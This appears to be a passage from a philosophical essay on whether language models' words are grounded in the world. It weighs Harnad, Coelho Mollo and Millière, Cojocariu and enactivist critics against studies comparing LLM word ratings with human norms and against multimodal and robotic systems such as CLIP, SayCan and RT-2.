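*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues against Harnad's 1990 proposal but does not seem to answer this later objection. It argues that sensorimotor grounding merely links one representation to another. That would not satisfy Harnad, since being able to recognise a horse is a relation to horses, not to a picture in the head.

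The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, though. A pupil who knows no Chinese might have a teacher who rewards only true Chinese sentences about zebras. After years of practice, the pupil might produce new ones that are nearly always true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that some of the pupil's internal states now carry information about zebras and have the function of carrying it. Harnad could say that the pupil has no idea what the sentences mean. Both could be right, because the first claim is about reference and the second is about understanding.

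Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, denies even the claim about reference. Teleosemantics became credible through cases like the frog, which goes hungry if it keeps snapping at shadows. The frog both represents the fly and needs to eat it. With an LLM, these roles are separate. The rater is in touch with the world, while the model receives only a number that makes some texts more likely than others. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters, and that training selects for text that satisfies people who have such a connection.

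Cojocariu also separates causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cell stops firing when the fly leaves, but nothing changes in an LLM when a fire goes out, even though real fires influenced the texts that shaped its weights. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an LLM from Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" and "heavy" soon changes, because outside there is no air and everything weighs less. The LLM keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

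Coupling of this kind can't be necessary for every thought, since people think about Napoleon, who died in 1821 and whom no one alive has perceived. The Mars story is also weaker evidence than it seems. An LLM that knew its users lived on Mars would be unlikely to recommend fresh air, because people on Earth have written a lot about the Martian atmosphere. An LLM that didn't know this would make the same mistake as a settler who slept through the journey and woke up believing she was still on Earth. Her belief would be false but still about the world.

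The point about whose needs drive the selection is harder to answer. Cojocariu holds that the purposes that matter in teleosemantics are those of an organism that could die from getting things wrong. This would give Chemero the link between caring and meaning that his comment lacks. If a state can mean something only when its owner has something to lose, then the states of a system with nothing at stake can't mean anything.

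Coelho Mollo and Millière do not seem to have replied to Cojocariu, whose paper came out in May 2026. Their theory suggests they could reply that learning can select states even when mistakes do no harm. Someone who takes up Othello for fun comes to represent the board, though nobody's survival depends on it. Cojocariu would have to say that these states get their meaning from others that the player acquired earlier, as a living child among real things. This fits Cojocariu's account of language development, in which a child gets to know dogs by meeting them, then attaches the word "dog" to what she already knows, and only later learns to reason with the word on its own. Cojocariu considers this order irreversible, and so thinks that giving a camera to a system that began with words would not supply what it missed.

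## Evidence from human comparisons, multimodal models and robots

If a living body shapes what words mean to people, a model without one should do worst on the parts of meaning that involve the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on about 4,400 English words.

### Rating a flower

The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features that aren't tied to a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant, how exciting or how easy to picture something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body, so "flower" has one score for smell and another for the hands. Xu and colleagues asked the same questions of GPT-3.5 and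 PaLM, which were trained only on text, and of GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

The Lancaster questions didn't work at first because the models kept answering that they had no body to experience anything with. The researchers then asked how much *human beings* experience each thing. The test therefore measures how accurately a model can describe human experience, which it could in principle learn to do from text.

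People don't agree perfectly with one another, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. The table gives the number of features on which a model's agreement with individual people was not measurably worse than this benchmark.

| | No particular sense or limb (7 features) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
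| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. On hands and arms, it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gives typical answers avoids individual quirks. But GPT-4 also did fairly well against the averaged ratings, where those quirks cancel out. Its rank correlation was 0.66 for hands and arms, slightly above the 0.64 for how exciting a thing is. Its best scores, both 0.93, were for how pleasant and how concrete things are.

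Xu and colleagues also checked whether words that people rated similarly got similar ratings from each model. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-bodily features, but 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement. The weakness on movement is therefore more consistent across the models than the weakness on the senses.

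They offer two explanations for it. People may seldom write down what their limbs are doing, or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. Only the second would help Chemero, and the ratings can't decide between them. For the senses, there is some evidence that language can fill a gap. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight organise colour words much as sighted people do. (Chemero could reply that blind people have living bodies.)

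Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the features that people's ratings tie to vision. A feature's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, although neither GPT model had a sense of touch. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than image training. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4, which they take as more evidence that LLMs have trouble with the senses and movement. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, however, so its result also suggests that a model can do as well as GPT-4 without training on images.

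### The sandwich wrapper

In an older test about unusual uses for objects, GPT-3 wrongly chose a stone over a paper map for fanning barbecue coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. Over the whole set of questions, it did better than a language model from two decades earlier but significantly worse than people.

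The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones, a doctoral student in cognitive science, explained these results in The Conversation. They argued that people know what they can do with a wrapper because they have hands that fold paper and a head of hair about the right size. In their view, a model without arms and hands can only fake this knowledge, using something similar it has come across in text.

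GPT-4 then answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggested that its size, its training on images or earlier exposure to the questions might explain this. They still found a new question that it got wrong. It judged that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with the bottom cut off, although the cup becomes a tube and the bulb becomes a bowl. One trick question is weak evidence. If GPT-3 failed because it had no hands, GPT-4 should have failed too. Someone who keeps looking for stranger questions is no longer claiming that models without bodies can't work out what things are good for, only that they haven't worked out all of it.

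Both tests used models released between 2020 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do.

### Cameras and borrowed arms

Glenberg and Jones compare a model trained on images to a child who learns about the world from television. They think this is easier than learning from the radio, but that human-like understanding also requires interacting with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images are not enough, but for a different reason. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that neither multimodality nor embodiment is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. Its two conditions for grounding are that a state carries information about the world and that it was selected for doing so, and they think a text-only model can meet both. To show that cameras and bodies aren't sufficient, they describe systems that have them but lack the right training.

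OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures with captions. In training, it scores how well a picture fits each of many captions, and it receives a larger penalty the lower the probability it gives the right one. Suppose there are only two captions, and a photograph of a dog scores 2 for "a dog on a beach" and 1 for "a bowl of soup". The right caption gets a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If training moves the scores to 3 and 0, the probability rises to 0.95 and the penalty falls to 0.05. Training rewards CLIP for picking the caption that came with the picture, whether or not that caption is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP is a poor candidate for grounding.

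This seems harsh, since they accept that training Othello-GPT on moves can select states that track the board, because tracking the board helps to predict moves. Tracking dogs similarly helps CLIP match captions to pictures of dogs, and dogs helped cause both the captions and the pictures. To treat the two cases differently, they would have to show that CLIP can do this with simpler cues, such as the texture of fur, whereas Othello-GPT had to track the board.

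Engineers can also attach an image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors, to a trained language model. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a simple linear map from the encoder to the language model was often enough to get accurate captions. If the language model's weights stay the same, its state for "dog" has the same history, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account the pictures can't give it a new meaning. The result gives more support to Piantadosi and Hill, because such a simple map could hardly work unless concepts learned from text had much the same layout as concepts learned from pictures.

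SayCan does something similar with a robot. Its language model estimates how useful each available action would be, and a separate component estimates whether the robot could carry it out from where it is. If someone has spilled a drink, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3, but with no sponge within reach, the other component gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. If it later drops the sponge, the language model does not change. The robot's successes and failures did not shape the model's states, so they can't affect what those states are about.

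### Training that includes movement

Coelho Mollo and Millière take a different view of vision-language-action models, which learn from images, language and movement together. RT-2, also from Google, starts from a model that handles text and images. Further training adjusts the same weights so that the model can also output movements, coded as tokens for how far to move and turn the arm and how far to close the gripper. The same internal state can then help the model both to read the word "sponge" and to reach for a sponge.

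The blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives newer examples, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. According to the summary, training in these systems links perception, action and success, and some internal states survive because they help the system choose actions that "make the world come out a ...". That would give the states a function that concerns the world, in addition to any inherited from the language model.

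However, much of this training is imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Training penalizes the model according to how far it departs from the recordings, so if they showed failed attempts, it would learn to reproduce those.

In a preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding doesn't automatically bring referential grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have extensive sensorimotor grounding, linking "dog" to sights, barks and the movements of stroking. But it would only have learned to continue recordings, as an LLM learns to continue text. The same reasoning applies to a robot that has only learned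 to continue demonstrations. They could reply that such a robot may still have referential grounding because engineers kept the demonstrations that succeeded, much as a careful rater prefers "Canberra" because it is the capital. They wouldn't need this reply for a robot that also learns from its own successes and failures.

Suppose a robot trained in this way packs car parts in a factory and hardly ever drops one. It must have states that carry information about where the parts are, or it couldn't grasp them. Whether those states also have the function of carrying that information depends on how the robot was trained, which can't be inferred from its success rate.

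A general-purpose language model that could control a robot's limbs without special training in movement would be more relevant to Glenberg and Jones's argument. Such a model would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a model without limbs can only fake knowledge of what limbs can do.

Neither kind of success would show that the system understands what it is doing. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog, pointed out that engineers also tune simple controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A car's cruise control, for instance, opens the throttle when the car is too slow. If such tuning is enough for meaning, then something in the cruise control means that the car is going too slowly. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, since they already credit edge-detecting nerve cells with meaning but not with understanding. But a system's having meaning counts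 less against Chemero if so little is needed to have it.

### Nothing to lose

Enactivists object that nothing is at stake for any of these systems. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann cite Chemero's comment when they argue that the body drives human language as well as making it possible. They start from the precariousness of living bodies, and add that whatever a body does to stay alive also creates new needs, as when an animal gets hungrier while searching for food.

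Birhane and McGann think conversation is precarious too, because understanding between two people is always at risk of failing and both work to repair it. In one study they cite, people asked for clarification every 84 seconds on average. Birhane and McGann also use the term "precarity" for a person's exposure to exploitation, injustice and other harm from taking part in social life.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak". When platforms began to filter posts about death and sex, users started writing "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". They invented these words because the subjects mattered to them, and the words caught on because others knew at once why someone would need them. Birhane and McGann accept that an LLM could swap words if prompted, but doubt that it would do so unprompted to keep a conversation going. If LLMs were under any such pressure, they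 write, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

Something like this has since happened. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they nearly always turned to consciousness and often went on to spiritual themes. Neither copy would have lost anything by discussing another subject, and the drift probably reflects patterns learned in training. Whether a model steers a conversation is therefore a poor test of whether it has anything at stake.

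*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets out three conditions for being an agent in one's own right. The system must produce, or at least sustain, itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms must come from that self-maintenance, so that things are good or bad for the system itself. And it must be the source of its actions, adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings according to those norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemistry builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because that chemistry needs sugar, and it swims to get more.

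They find that an LLM fails the first two tests, because people build and maintain it and its training objective comes from outside. They accept that it partly passes the third when engineers give it memory, tools and the ability to plan. A factory robot does better on the third test, since what it sees depends on how it has just moved. But packing car parts doesn't maintain the robot, and a badly packed box is bad only for the factory's owner.

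### Meaning, caring and being human

One can accept all this and still question Cojocariu's view that meaning requires precariousness. Having something to lose doesn't determine what a state is about. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients but can't feed them, so the state that guides a bacterium could mean sugar, food or anything that triggers a certain receptor. This is the problem of the frog and the fly again, and the risk of starving doesn't solve it. Precariousness could still be necessary for meaning without being sufficient, but that needs its own argument.

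The word ratings give some reason to doubt that caring is necessary for meaning. GPT-4's ratings for pleasantness were among its best, well ahead of its ratings for what people do with their hands. If meaning depended on caring, one might expect a model with nothing at stake to do worst at judging what is good or bad. Chemero can reply that GPT-4 was reporting what people care about, and that knowing funerals are sad is different from being sad at one. That is a good reply about caring, but in making it he would concede that a system can know a good deal about what matters to people when nothing matters to it. He would then have to explain why this knowledge doesn't include knowing what "sad" means.

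The link between precariousness and caring is much more plausible, because it is hard to see how anything could matter to a system that continues unchanged whatever happens. But the risk need not be death. Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can sustain itself as a body does, because each habit survives only by being exercised. They say, for example, that they struggle to get their sentences right because they identify as philosophers. Their account helps explain why people care about chess or how they will be remembered, though neither keeps anyone alive.

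Precariousness is easiest to defend as a condition for being like a human, since all humans are precarious and much of what they say is about staying alive, fed and loved. In the title of his comment, Chemero claims only that LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied, and no work with robots has refuted that. But this claim is weaker than the one about meaning, because a being could differ from humans in this way and still understand what it said.

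A battery doesn't make a robot precarious in the way an animal is, because a robot that runs flat can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when someone charges it, while a mouse that stops breathing begins to break down within minutes. Engineers could write a program that deletes the robot's software whenever it fails at a task, but the robot's norms would then come from the engineers, which is what Barandiaran and Almendros object to in LLMs. They would ask for a machine whose own activity keeps rebuilding the parts or habits that make the activity possible.

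Their conditions do not require such a machine to be made of cells. Birhane and McGann also allow that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, though they would not accept fluent text as evidence of success. Barandiaran and Almendros describe what LLMs lack as a living body "real or simulated", which seems to allow for an organism that exists only in a computer. Chemero probably would not agree, because the people in his account live in a material and cultural world with others, and a simulated organism would need such a world too.
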